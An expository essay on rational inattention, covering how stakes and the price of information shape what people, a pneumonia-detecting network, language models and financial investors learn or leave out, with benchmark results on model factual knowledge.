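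Evidence from other countries fits this pattern. Firms in Uruguay, where inflation had long been around 8 percent, barely changed their short-term forecasts when they received inflation figures, while firms in low-inflation New Zealand changed theirs a great deal. In Italy, Weber and colleagues followed a panel of firms for a decade and found that the figures had less effect as inflation rose. In early 2023, more than 60 percent of households in the euro area reported paying more attention to inflation than a year earlier. Weber and colleagues also cite research showing that in many countries, internet searches for "inflation" rise with the inflation rate only once it passes about 4 percent. Such a threshold makes sense if looking something up takes a fixed amount of effort.

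Higher stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the news media also covered inflation more, which made information about it easier to get. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) summarizes work by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt on two opposing effects of higher stakes. People can learn more before a survey, so the figure they receive affects them less, but they can also study the figure more carefully when they receive it. The figure's effect declined, which suggests that learning beforehand mattered more in this case.

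Wang's study uses data on job postings from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, to estimate the cost to workers of finding out whether a task suits them. This cost was close to zero when the posting specified both what the work was and how much there would be. According to the model, halving the cost would raise the average chance that a worker takes a task from 2.6 percent to 8.9 percent, and full information would raise it to 12.9 percent.

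By this estimate, halving the cost would have about 60 percent of the effect of removing it. But these predictions come from a per-bit model, which overstates how strongly participants in the ball experiments responded to stakes. If the workers are similar, halving the cost would affect them less than predicted.

### Retraining a pneumonia detector

The loss function, the formula that assigns a penalty to each error during training, partly sets the stakes for a trained AI system. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) used the loss function to study how stakes affect CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for diseases in chest X-rays. They retrained it to detect pneumonia in a set of 112,120 X-rays, only 1.3 percent of which were labeled as pneumonia.

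The network gives each X-ray a score, a, between 0 and 1. The penalty is

−β × log(a) if the patient has pneumonia, and −(1 − β) × log(1 − a) if not.

The weight β determines how much errors on pneumonia cases count. At 0.7, an error on a pneumonia case counts a little over twice as much as an equally large error on a healthy one. At 0.9, it counts 9 times as much, and at 0.99, 99 times. The original developers had used about 0.99, partly to keep the network from labeling every X-ray healthy, which would be right nearly 99 percent of the time. Caplin, Martin and Marx trained the network 400 times at each weight and averaged the results to reduce random variation.

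A high weight inflates the scores. At a weight of 0.99, the network minimizes its penalty by giving a patient with a 1.3 percent chance of pneumonia a score of about 57 percent. The scores followed this pattern closely, so the researchers could work backward from each score to the probability it implied and separate what the network had learned from the penalty's effect on its scores.

They then scored what the network had learned at each weight under all three penalties. The table shows the average loss per X-ray, in hundredths, where lower is better.

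| Weight used for scoring | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training at 0.7 gave the best result in every row. Even someone who considers a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm would do better to train the network at 0.7 and adjust the scores afterward.

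The differences are small. For comparison, a detector that ignored the X-rays and gave every patient the same score would have a loss of 4.02, 3.67 or 1.54, depending on the penalty. Training at 0.99 instead of 0.7 reduced the improvement over this detector by about 3 to 5 percent.

The network learned less at 0.99 because raising the weight on pneumonia cases lowers the weight on healthy ones. Raising β from 0.7 to 0.99 makes errors on pneumonia cases count 1.4 times as much, but it makes errors on healthy patients, who are almost everyone, count only a thirtieth as much. The loss from ignoring the X-rays falls by more than 60 percent, so less is at stake overall even though the relative stake of the rare disease is higher. In an earlier version of the study, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) similarly explain that a lower weight on pneumonia makes more learning worthwhile because it puts more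 weight on the far more common healthy cases.

### Learning as if it had a price

The experiment also tests two theories of how the network learns, which correspond to the fixed capacity and the fixed price in the stocking example. If the network had a fixed capacity and used it as well as possible, training it with a given penalty should produce the lowest loss under that penalty. The table shows that it didn't at 0.9 or 0.99, and Caplin and colleagues reject the fixed-capacity theory (p = 0.001).

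The results are consistent with a theory in which the network behaves as if learning carried a penalty, on top of the losses it is trained to reduce. Caplin and colleagues call this penalty a pseudo-cost, and it needn't match the time, money or electricity that training uses. Machine learning researchers have a related idea called implicit regularization, in which training behaves as if it penalized complicated models even though the code contains no such penalty.

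A pseudo-cost could explain the table's results for the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.99. Under the 0.99 penalty, using what the network learned at 0.7 would reduce the loss by 0.005. Under the 0.7 penalty, using what it learned at 0.99 would increase the loss by 0.012. Both results make sense if the pseudo-cost of what the network learned at 0.7 is higher by between 0.005 and 0.012. The extra knowledge then reduces the loss by more than it adds in pseudo-cost at 0.7, but by less at 0.99.

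If the first number had been larger than the second, no pseudo-cost could have explained both choices. The full test applies the same reasoning to all three weights. The network passed, and it would have failed if the same three results had been matched to the weights in any other order. But when Caplin and colleagues resampled their data, only 53 percent of the samples met the condition exactly. The data are compatible with costly learning but don't strongly confirm it.

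A pseudo-cost could come from ordinary programming choices. Caplin and colleagues point out in the earlier version that training code often uses the loss to decide when to stop or when to make smaller adjustments. When less is at stake, improvements in the loss are smaller, so such a rule may end the learning sooner. The experiment didn't test whether this happened.

Caplin and colleagues also leave open whether pseudo-costs reflect the real use of computing resources. If they don't, cheaper chips won't automatically lead a network to learn what it previously left out. Someone may also have to change the stopping rule or the loss function.

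### Difficulty and stakes in language models

The X-ray network responded to stakes during training. A language model can also adjust its effort while it works, by reasoning longer before it answers.

Early reasoning models were often bad at matching how much computation they used to how hard a problem was. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that such models used a lot of computation on very easy problems, often solving them again after reaching the right answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder, but past a certain point they reasoned less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

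Reasoning less on the hardest puzzles isn't necessarily a mistake. If an extra thousand tokens won't lead to a solution, a model with a reason to save tokens shouldn't use them. Solving an easy sum several times is harder to justify, unless the model has no reason to save tokens. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested in both studies, so the studies are better evidence of how models can misallocate effort than of how well current models allocate it.

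They also varied difficulty, not stakes. A model could reason longer about hard problems and still give equal thought to a trivial question and a dangerous one. Training may encourage this. If every correct answer earns the same reward, a model has no direct incentive to check more carefully when an error would do more harm. A better test would give a model the same problem several times, charge for each token, change only the stated loss from an error, and measure whether the amount of checking changes.

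### Choosing what to think about

An agent that matches its effort to the stakes first has to judge what is worth thinking about, and this judgment takes computation too. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald analyzed the problem in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action, with a value that depends on how it might change what the agent does next. In simplified form,

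value of a computation = expected payoff of the action chosen afterward − expected payoff of the action that looks best now − cost of the time and resources used.

The agent doesn't know the result of a computation before doing it, so it has to estimate the computation's value. That estimate is itself a computation, whose value would also have to be estimated, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoid this by using rough estimates that take little effort, based for instance on how often similar computations have changed the agent's choice. Another shortcut is to value each computation as if the agent had to act right after it.

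This shortcut fails when several computations are useful only together. For the truck program, a single traffic report that was right 80 percent of the time had no value. Five such reports would be worth buying at $1 each, but a program that evaluates them one at a time would never buy the first.

Screening to find what matters can also cost more than it saves. Suppose the stocking program carries 1,000 products and knows which nine matter most, but has to run a ten-cent estimate on each of the others to find out whether it deserves research. If the losses follow the $100/k² pattern, ignorance about all 991 costs $10.42 a week. Estimating each of them once a week would cost $99.10, so the program should leave them alone. If the price of an estimate fell to a tenth of a cent, screening them all would cost 99 cents and could save money. Cheaper computation can thus help an agent discover what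 to model, as well as make the modeling cheaper.

Both calculations assume that the agent has a list of things it could look into. A dispatching program that doesn't represent weight limits on bridges can't estimate how likely a truck is to exceed one or how much harm that would do. It therefore can't weigh the benefit of checking the limit against the cost of the computation, and it won't check even if computation is free and the stakes are enormous. Similarly, a larger bonus gave the students who turned over the wrong cards a reason to think harder but no information about what they were missing.

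An agent can get around this only indirectly. It can spend part of its budget exploring without a specific question in mind, and judge the value of doing so by how often exploration has turned up something useful before. It can also investigate when its predictions fail, for example when trucks keep arriving late for reasons its model can't explain. Cheaper computation lets an agent do more of both. But if a weight limit has never caused a problem, there is no failed prediction to investigate, and past exploration is a poor guide to how much the next discovery would be worth.

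## What do trained models leave out, and how does that change with size?

Language models mostly leave out what is rare in their training data, and larger models leave out less of it. Newer models don't seem to store many more obscure facts than older models of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning. A model with a search tool can still look up a fact it never learned, if it detects that the fact is missing.

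### Competing for room in a network

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that learn many tasks at once. In each task, the right answer depends on several features of the input, and a feature's variance measures how much of the answer depends on it. The tasks share one internal layer, whose width is the number of features it can hold.

The training objective is to minimize the average squared error over all examples. Leaving out a feature adds its variance to the error each time its task comes up, which raises the average by the task's frequency × the feature's variance. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest products.

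Suppose 95 percent of the examples come from a common task and 5 percent from a rare one. In both tasks, the features have variances of 100, 25, 11.1, 6.25, 4 and so on.

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 95.0 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 23.8 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 10.6 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 5.9 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 5.0 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 3.8 |

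A network of width 4 keeps only features of the common task. On the rare task, it does no better than always giving the average answer. The rare task's first feature has 16 times the variance of the common task's fourth, but it comes up only a nineteenth as often. A network of width 5 also learns that feature, but a network needs a width of 10 to learn the rare task's second feature.

The rule resembles reverse water-filling, with frequency in place of the stake. A complex task is at a disadvantage even if it is common, because its variance is spread over many features that each matter little. If the training data stay the same, a wider network keeps every feature that a narrower one keeps, so the set of features left out can only shrink as width grows.

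### Why small networks forget rare tasks

Training produces this ranking without calculating it, by adjusting the network slightly after each batch in whatever direction reduces the error on that batch. When the rare task appears, the update shifts some of the width-4 network's capacity from the common task's fourth feature to the rare task's first. This raises the error on the common task, so the following batches, which come almost entirely from that task, shift the capacity back. When the rare task next appears, the network has to start learning it again.

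A wider network avoids this loop because updates shrink as the error falls. Once the network has learned the common tasks well, their updates are too weak to overwrite what it learned from the rare task.

To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task but forgot it before the next such batch. Wide networks retained more and built on it. In the basic experiment, which had 32 tasks, training ten times as long didn't reduce the error further.

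Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, using OLMo, an openly published system for training them. They inserted into ordinary text two artificial tasks that could not have appeared elsewhere in the training data. In the first, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden ranking, and the model had to identify which of two came first. The second was addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. They varied how often examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

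The larger models learned the tasks even when examples were much rarer. They also did well on pairs of tokens they hadn't seen together, so they had learned the rule and not only the examples. Spacing the examples further apart made learning worse even when their total number stayed the same, as the explanation predicts.

The training updates are also consistent with this explanation. Huang and colleagues measured the similarity between the update that ordinary text produced and the one the ranking task needed, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In a model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the task relied on. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the average was below 0.0001.

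Two artificial tasks are a narrow test, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards, but the experiments show that a model can fail to learn something within its abilities because other material crowds it out. They also suggest that increasing that thing's share of the data can help without a larger model. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's share from 5 to 6 percent lifts its first feature to 6.0 and lowers the common task's fourth to just under 5.9, so the network of width 4 now learns the rare task's first feature.

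### How far down the list a larger model gets

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of size in models that people use. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. An automated service checked the models' 8,913 references. In a sample that people also checked, it never accepted an invented reference, though it rejected 17 real ones.

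Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models in the main analysis, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives these scores:

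| Parameters | Topic with 1,000,000 works | Topic with 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 40 billion | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Each model does about as well on the small topic as a model a tenth of its size does on the large one. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum inside σ. To cancel that, log₁₀ S has to fall by 1.48/0.46, or about 3.2, which makes the topic roughly 1,650 times smaller. When Smith and colleagues counted only whether the title was right, the coefficients were 2.08 and 0.52, so the topic would have to be 10,000 times smaller.

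Those factors probably exaggerate how much rarer the recalled facts are. A topic with few publications can still have some famous ones, and each model could list the ten works it recalled best. The advance appears slower when measured by citation counts. Among the references that models got right, the median number of citations fell by a little over half for each tenfold increase in size. It was 2,419 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for one with 405 billion. The formula also leaves 40 percent of the variation in scores unexplained, and some models of equal size differed considerably.

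The smallest models filled the gaps with stock answers. One with a billion parameters gave nine political science references, eight of which were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

Even the largest models leave out a good deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. By the formula, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, while Smith and colleagues estimate 50 trillion.

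### Do newer models of the same size know more?

Some knowledge can be worked out from other knowledge, so a better-designed model can do more with the same parameters. But a model has to store facts it can't work out, such as the year a museum was founded. If that could be any of the last 500 years, storing it takes about 9 bits. Language models store an estimated two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, according to earlier research.

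*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such facts to measure how much knowledge a model holds. Its 1,400 questions cover topics such as the opening years of bridges and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li gave the questions to six reference models of increasing capability and sorted each question into one of seven difficulty tiers based on which model was the first to answer it correctly.

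Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the score. The gain was about 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest. Small models already get most of the easiest facts right, and even the largest get few of the hardest right, so extra size helps most with the facts in between.

Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to find out whether newer models hold more factual knowledge at the same size. At a fixed size, factual knowledge scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had improved as fast as the abilities that reasoning tests measure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by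 about 2 points a month.

The data don't rule out slow progress. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 points a year, which is as much as a model would gain by becoming 1.8 times as large. A year of progress at the pace of reasoning would be equivalent to becoming more than ten times as large.

Much of the estimated fall in the price of information, λ, came from better algorithms. If algorithms do little to help models store facts, the price of storing a fact falls only about as fast as the price of hardware.

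Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this by using only some of their parameters for each token, which limits the computation they need. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted such a model's knowledge much better than the number used per token, and Smith and colleagues found something similar. A developer can therefore add storage without a matching increase in computation per answer.

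An entity's popularity only roughly predicts what a model knows about it, because each fact has to appear often enough itself. Texts about a famous bridge, for example, seldom mention when it opened. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73 percent of the time but the founding year only 47 percent of the time. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30 and 26 percent.

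Li's test can't show whether models lose some facts as they grow. Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't, which Li took as a sign that the questions were ambiguous. This is a sensible way to clean a test, but it also removes questions about any facts the larger model really had lost.

### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

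Li's test gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that often declines to answer can score low on questions it could have answered correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent, and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15 percent of the questions and the newer one declined 85 percent. Much of the drop in score may therefore come from the newer model declining more often, rather than from lost knowledge.

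Li adopted this scoring after two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the first version's scoring didn't match its description and that its estimates for leading models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. The penalty had also kept every model near zero on the hardest tier, because wrong guesses canceled out right answers. With the penalty removed, the best models score 22 to 28 percent there, perhaps partly by luck.

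Epoch AI had a similar problem with its version of *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models not to abstain and retired the older scores. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5 percent on *SimpleQA Verified* and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 percent.

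*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports two separate scores for each model on a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a model that is right and wrong equally often scores 0.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that no frontier model scored much above 0. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5 led its ranking on accuracy, with 57 percent. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder set that remains, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67.

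Size probably explains part of the rise. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a strong relationship between accuracy and size among open-weight models. Companies don't disclose the sizes of most leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from better data or training.

Declining to answer rather than giving a wrong answer follows a different pattern, and a model that has little knowledge can still do it well. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8 percent, though its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters.

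A model can also learn more and become less likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 percent, up from 65.4) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 percent, up from 63.6). Wrong answers rose from about 22 to 24 percent of all questions, which canceled the accuracy gain in the net score.

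### Is this rational inattention?

The pattern looks like the one in the theory, with a threshold that falls as capacity grows. But errors in predicting text set that threshold, and the people who use the model care about other losses.

Suppose a dangerous interaction between two drugs appears in ten training documents and a celebrity's catchphrase appears in a million. Training penalizes a language model about equally for an error on either, but the catchphrase comes up 100,000 times as often, so a small model will learn the catchphrase. That priority suits the training objective, but a doctor relying on the model would want the interaction to come first, because an error about the drugs could kill someone and an error about the catchphrase is harmless.

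A trained model's parameters are fixed before anyone asks it a question, so raising the stakes won't make it store more facts. If it didn't learn about a drug interaction in training, telling it that a life depends on the answer won't add that fact.

Letting a model reason for longer helps only a little. Extended reasoning raised the average score by 2.3 points across the 30 models Li compared. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in the hardest tier. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve facts it half remembers, but it doesn't add facts that training left out. So cheaper inference alone barely reduces this kind of ignorance.

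A developer can change the ranking before or during training. Retraining the pneumonia detector with a different loss weight changed what it learned, and repeating something in a language model's training data has a comparable effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. With either method, the developer has to know in advance which rare things will be important.

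### Teaching a small model rare facts

A small model can't learn rare facts through ordinary training, but it may have the capacity to store them. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tested this with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model each source document and had it come up with ways to study the text, such as paraphrasing, self-testing or putting events on a timeline. The model then used these methods to write study material, which they used for training.

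| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7% |
| Training on the documents, repeated | 16% |
| Training on paraphrases | 26% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Training on Active Reading material | 66% |
| No further training, but the document supplied with the question | 66% |

Lin and colleagues used the same amount of generated text, about 4 billion words, for each of the last three training methods. The paraphrases and the questions contained the needed answers about as often as the Active Reading material did. The difference most likely arose because the Active Reading material presented each fact in many more forms.

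The documents behind those questions make up only about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other documents, the model got substantially fewer of the original questions right. New facts had replaced old ones, which changed what the model left out. Faster learning and a larger share of ordinary text restored its performance, so limited capacity wasn't the only cause.

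They then trained a model, WikiExpert-8B, on a trillion tokens of study material covering all of Wikipedia. It scored 23.5 percent on SimpleQA, a broader test of obscure facts, up from 7.3 percent. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1 percent. On more widely known trivia, the Llama model was well ahead, with 82.7 percent against 68.5.

Li's finding that newer models know no more than older ones of the same size therefore reflects how developers usually train them. WikiExpert-8B outperformed a model 50 times its size on the facts its training targeted. But the drop from 66 percent on a small selection of articles to 23.5 percent after training on the whole encyclopedia is large, and the limit imposed by model size may account for part of it.

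### Storing a fact or looking it up

The other way to deal with a rare fact is to give the model a document that contains it, as in the last row of the table above. Given the right document, the untrained model did as well as the trained one. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters and trained to follow instructions, got 91 percent when given the document. On questions about company finances, many of which also require reasoning, supplying the documents worked much better than any kind of training, with 44 percent correct compared with 27.

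Real systems have to find the document first. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests that Google published in December 2025, scored models on one group of questions they answered from memory and another group they answered with a search tool.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% |

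The two columns use different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the benefit of search. But the models' rankings can still be compared, and Claude 4.5 Opus was far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and well ahead of it with search. Its low score from memory may come partly from declining to answer, but what a model can recite is still a poor predictor of what it can find out.

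Whether to train a fact into a model or have the model look it up depends on how often the fact will be needed. Suppose training a fact in costs $1 and looking it up costs one cent. Training is worthwhile only for facts the model will use more than a hundred times. If cheaper computation cuts both costs tenfold, that threshold stays the same. But some facts that weren't worth a one-cent search become worth looking up, so the model can draw on more facts without memorizing more of them.

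An agent with search can fill a gap in its memory when the missing information becomes relevant. Whether it does can depend on the stakes of the task, which didn't affect what the model learned in training. A model that learned the catchphrase but missed the drug interaction can still look up the interaction before it advises a patient.

A model has to detect that it lacks information before it will search for it. If it fills the gap with a confident guess, nothing prompts a search, as with the dispatching program whose 99 percent confidence in the bridge was wrong. A small model that reliably detects when it lacks information could therefore act on better information than a larger one that guesses, as long as someone has written the answer down where a search can find it.

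## What happened when information became cheap for people and markets?

As financial data became cheaper to process, investors came to know far more about large, fast-growing American companies, but not about most others. Stock analysts also got better at forecasting the coming year's earnings, but worse at forecasting earnings several years ahead.

In the stocking example, where each product's losses are separate and all information has the same price, cheaper information never makes the program less informed about any product. Financial markets meet neither condition, because the value of information about a share depends on what other traders know, and new technology makes some kinds of information cheaper than others.

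### From companies to other traders' orders

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019), in *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, model investors who can study a company's business to help predict its dividends. The investors can also study the orders of uninformed traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

Data on orders helps an investor interpret a share's price, even though it doesn't predict dividends. Suppose a share falls by $2. The company may be in trouble if well-informed traders are selling, but the share is a bargain if someone is selling to pay for a house. An investor who can tell the difference can buy the bargains and work out from the price what the informed traders know.

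When nobody has researched the company, order data is worthless, because the price holds no information to extract. It becomes more valuable as other investors' research makes the price more informative. Let C be how much the price moves with a unit of news about dividends, and D how much it moves with a unit of uninformed selling. Investors then do best to choose

order data ÷ company data = (C/D)² ÷ χ,

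where the amounts of data are measures of precision and χ is the difficulty of processing order data relative to company data. If χ is 1 and the price responds half as strongly to news as to uninformed selling, investors process four times as much company data as order data. If it responds twice as strongly to news, they process four times as much order data.

The table shows results from the simplest version of the model, in which a share pays out only once and χ is 1. Amounts are in the model's own units.

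| Processing capacity | Company data | Order data | Size of C relative to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 4,330 | 57 | 33 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

Between the second and third rows, capacity grows by 15 percent, but investors process 12 percent less company data. The technology has improved equally for both kinds of data, so investors shift only because the relative value of the two kinds has changed. Prices still become more informative, because investors who extract more information from the price also trade on it. The average investor knows more about future dividends while doing less original research.

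This simple version of the model has no solution beyond a capacity of 5,000. The result changes when shares last for years, as real ones do, because a share's value today then depends partly on its price tomorrow. If tomorrow's investors have more data, that price will react more strongly to news that nobody can know yet. This extra risk limits how informative today's price can become, and therefore the value of order data. In the long run, investors process more of both kinds of data, in a fixed proportion.

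Farboodi and Veldkamp fitted the full model to data on S&P 500 companies from 1985 to 2015, with processing growing about 20 percent a year. In the simulation, investors at first study companies almost exclusively. Their use of order data then overtakes their use of company data, which declines for a time before both grow together.

Some evidence is consistent with this. Since 2000, hedge funds that study company fundamentals have declined relative to funds with other strategies. Between 2004 and 2016, Google searches for "order flow" roughly tripled, while searches for "fundamental analysis" fell by about half. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this evidence suggestive, and it doesn't rule out other causes, such as changes in regulation or fashion.

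### Which companies investors learned about

*Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022) studied American companies outside finance from 1962 to 2016. It measured how closely share prices tracked earnings three years later, then adjusted for differences in growth and volatility. The adjusted measure estimates the proportion of uncertainty about a company's own earnings that investors' data had removed.

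| Type of company | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high-growth | 36% | 40% | 57% | 44% | 95% | 95% |
| Small, high-growth | 84% | 8% | 22% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Large, low-growth | 4% | 9% | 4% | 10% | 38% | 3% |
| Small, low-growth | 6% | 12% | 12% | 10% | 36% | 17% |

Large companies here are the 500 with the highest market value, and high-growth companies are those with a high market value relative to their assets. Investors learned more about every group in the 2000s, when financial firms widely adopted new information technology. The gain lasted only for large, high-growth companies. By the 2010s, investors knew as little about large, low-growth companies as they had in the 1960s.

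The individual figures are rough. The estimate for small, high-growth companies drops from 84 to 8 percent in one decade, and 95 percent is a cap the researchers set because their formula can give impossible values above 100. The long-run divergence between the groups is more reliable, and they found it statistically significant.

Farboodi and colleagues explain this by the value of the data. When a company is larger, an investor with good information about it can profit on more shares. In their model, the value of the first unit of data rises roughly with the square of a company's size, so doubling the size roughly quadruples the value. Faster growth multiplies it further. Large companies grew much larger in the 1990s and 2000s, so additional data about them became more valuable just as processing became cheaper.

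This resembles reverse water-filling, in which an agent puts its effort where ignorance is most harmful, but the match isn't perfect. In one decade, data about large, low-growth companies was the most valuable according to the model, yet investors still had less of it. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that research teams take time to build expertise and can't move immediately. They also had no direct evidence on whether some companies had become easier to study than others, which could explain part of the mismatch.

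Their results also count against part of Farboodi and Veldkamp's prediction. On a stricter measure, how accurately the price alone reveals a company's own earnings, prices became less informative for all four groups. Investors knew more about some companies, but the noise in prices grew faster. Prices may still have become better at reflecting news about the market as a whole.

### Better forecasts of this year, worse forecasts of later years

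Much of the new financial data describes the present. Satellite images of parking lots, card payments and social media posts can show how a retailer is doing this month, but they show little about which products it will sell in four years. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2021) examines how such data affected the work of stock analysts, who forecast company earnings over both short and long periods.

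In their model, an analyst divides effort between the near future, s, and the distant future, l. A simplified version of the cost of this effort is

a × s² + l² + s × l,

where a is the difficulty of getting short-term information. The last term means that effort on one forecast makes effort on the other more taxing. Suppose each unit of effort on either forecast is worth 10 to the analyst. If a is 1, the analyst puts 3.3 units into each. If new data lowers a to 0.75, short-term effort rises to 5 units and long-term effort falls to 2.5. Without the last term, long-term effort would have been 5 units both before and after.

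Forecasts of distant earnings don't necessarily get worse when forecasters put less effort into them, because knowing this year's earnings also helps predict later ones. In the model, long-term forecasts get worse only if near and distant earnings are weakly related or if forecasting both is hard enough.

To test this, Dessaint and colleagues collected forecasts by 14,379 analysts from 1983 to 2017. For each analyst, day and forecasting horizon, they calculated how much of the variation in actual earnings across companies the analyst's forecasts explained, which gave them 65.9 million observations. On average, forecasts for less than a year ahead explained 80 percent of the variation, and forecasts for more than four years ahead explained 31 percent.

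Between 1993 and 2017, as the number of data providers grew, the share explained rose by 11.5 percentage points for forecasts less than a year ahead and fell by 20 points for forecasts more than four years ahead. The slope also became steeper over time for individual analysts, so a change in who was making forecasts can't account for it. But many other things changed too, so the trend alone doesn't show that the data caused it.

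A second test used StockTwits, a social network where investors discuss stocks. It attracted users to different companies at different times, so some analysts gained a new source of information earlier than others. Dessaint and colleagues compared the analysts using 31.6 million observations from 2005 to 2017. An increase of one standard deviation in an analyst's exposure raised the share explained by 0.5 to 0.7 points for forecasts of up to a year and lowered it by 1.5 to 1.9 points for forecasts of more than two years. It made no clear difference for forecasts of one to two years.

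These effects are small, though StockTwits is only one source among hundreds. The shift was stronger among analysts who covered more companies, and weaker where a company's current earnings predicted its later earnings well. Both findings fit the explanation that analysts moved their effort from the distant future to the near future.

### When a rough answer displaces a precise one

Cheap information can also reduce the demand for better information about the same thing. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) models a market with two signals. A raw signal, such as a computer's quick reading of news reports, arrives first but may be noise. A processed signal takes longer and reveals whether the raw one was right.

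Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 and trades at $100. Then a favorable raw signal arrives, which has an 80 percent chance of being genuine and is otherwise meaningless. If nobody trades on the raw signal, an investor who later processes it and learns that it is genuine can buy at $100 and make $10. That happens 80 percent of the time, so the processed signal is worth $8 on average.

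If many traders act on the raw signal, they push the price up to $108 before the processed signal arrives. An investor who then learns that the raw signal was genuine makes only $2, while one who learns that it was meaningless can make $8 by selling a share worth $100 for $108. On average, the processed signal is worth only $3.20, so fewer investors will pay for it.

The effect reverses when the raw signal is unreliable. If the signal is genuine only 30 percent of the time, trading on it raises the value of the processed signal from $3 to $4.20, because there are more mistakes to correct. The effect changes direction at 50 percent in this simple calculation, and somewhere below 50 percent in the full model, which includes how information sellers adjust their prices.

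In Dugast and Foucault's theoretical model, if the raw signal is reliable enough, lowering its cost makes prices more informative at first but less informative in the end. They cite a study by Brian Weller that found prices contained less information about future earnings where algorithmic traders were more active. This finding is consistent with the model but doesn't isolate its mechanism.

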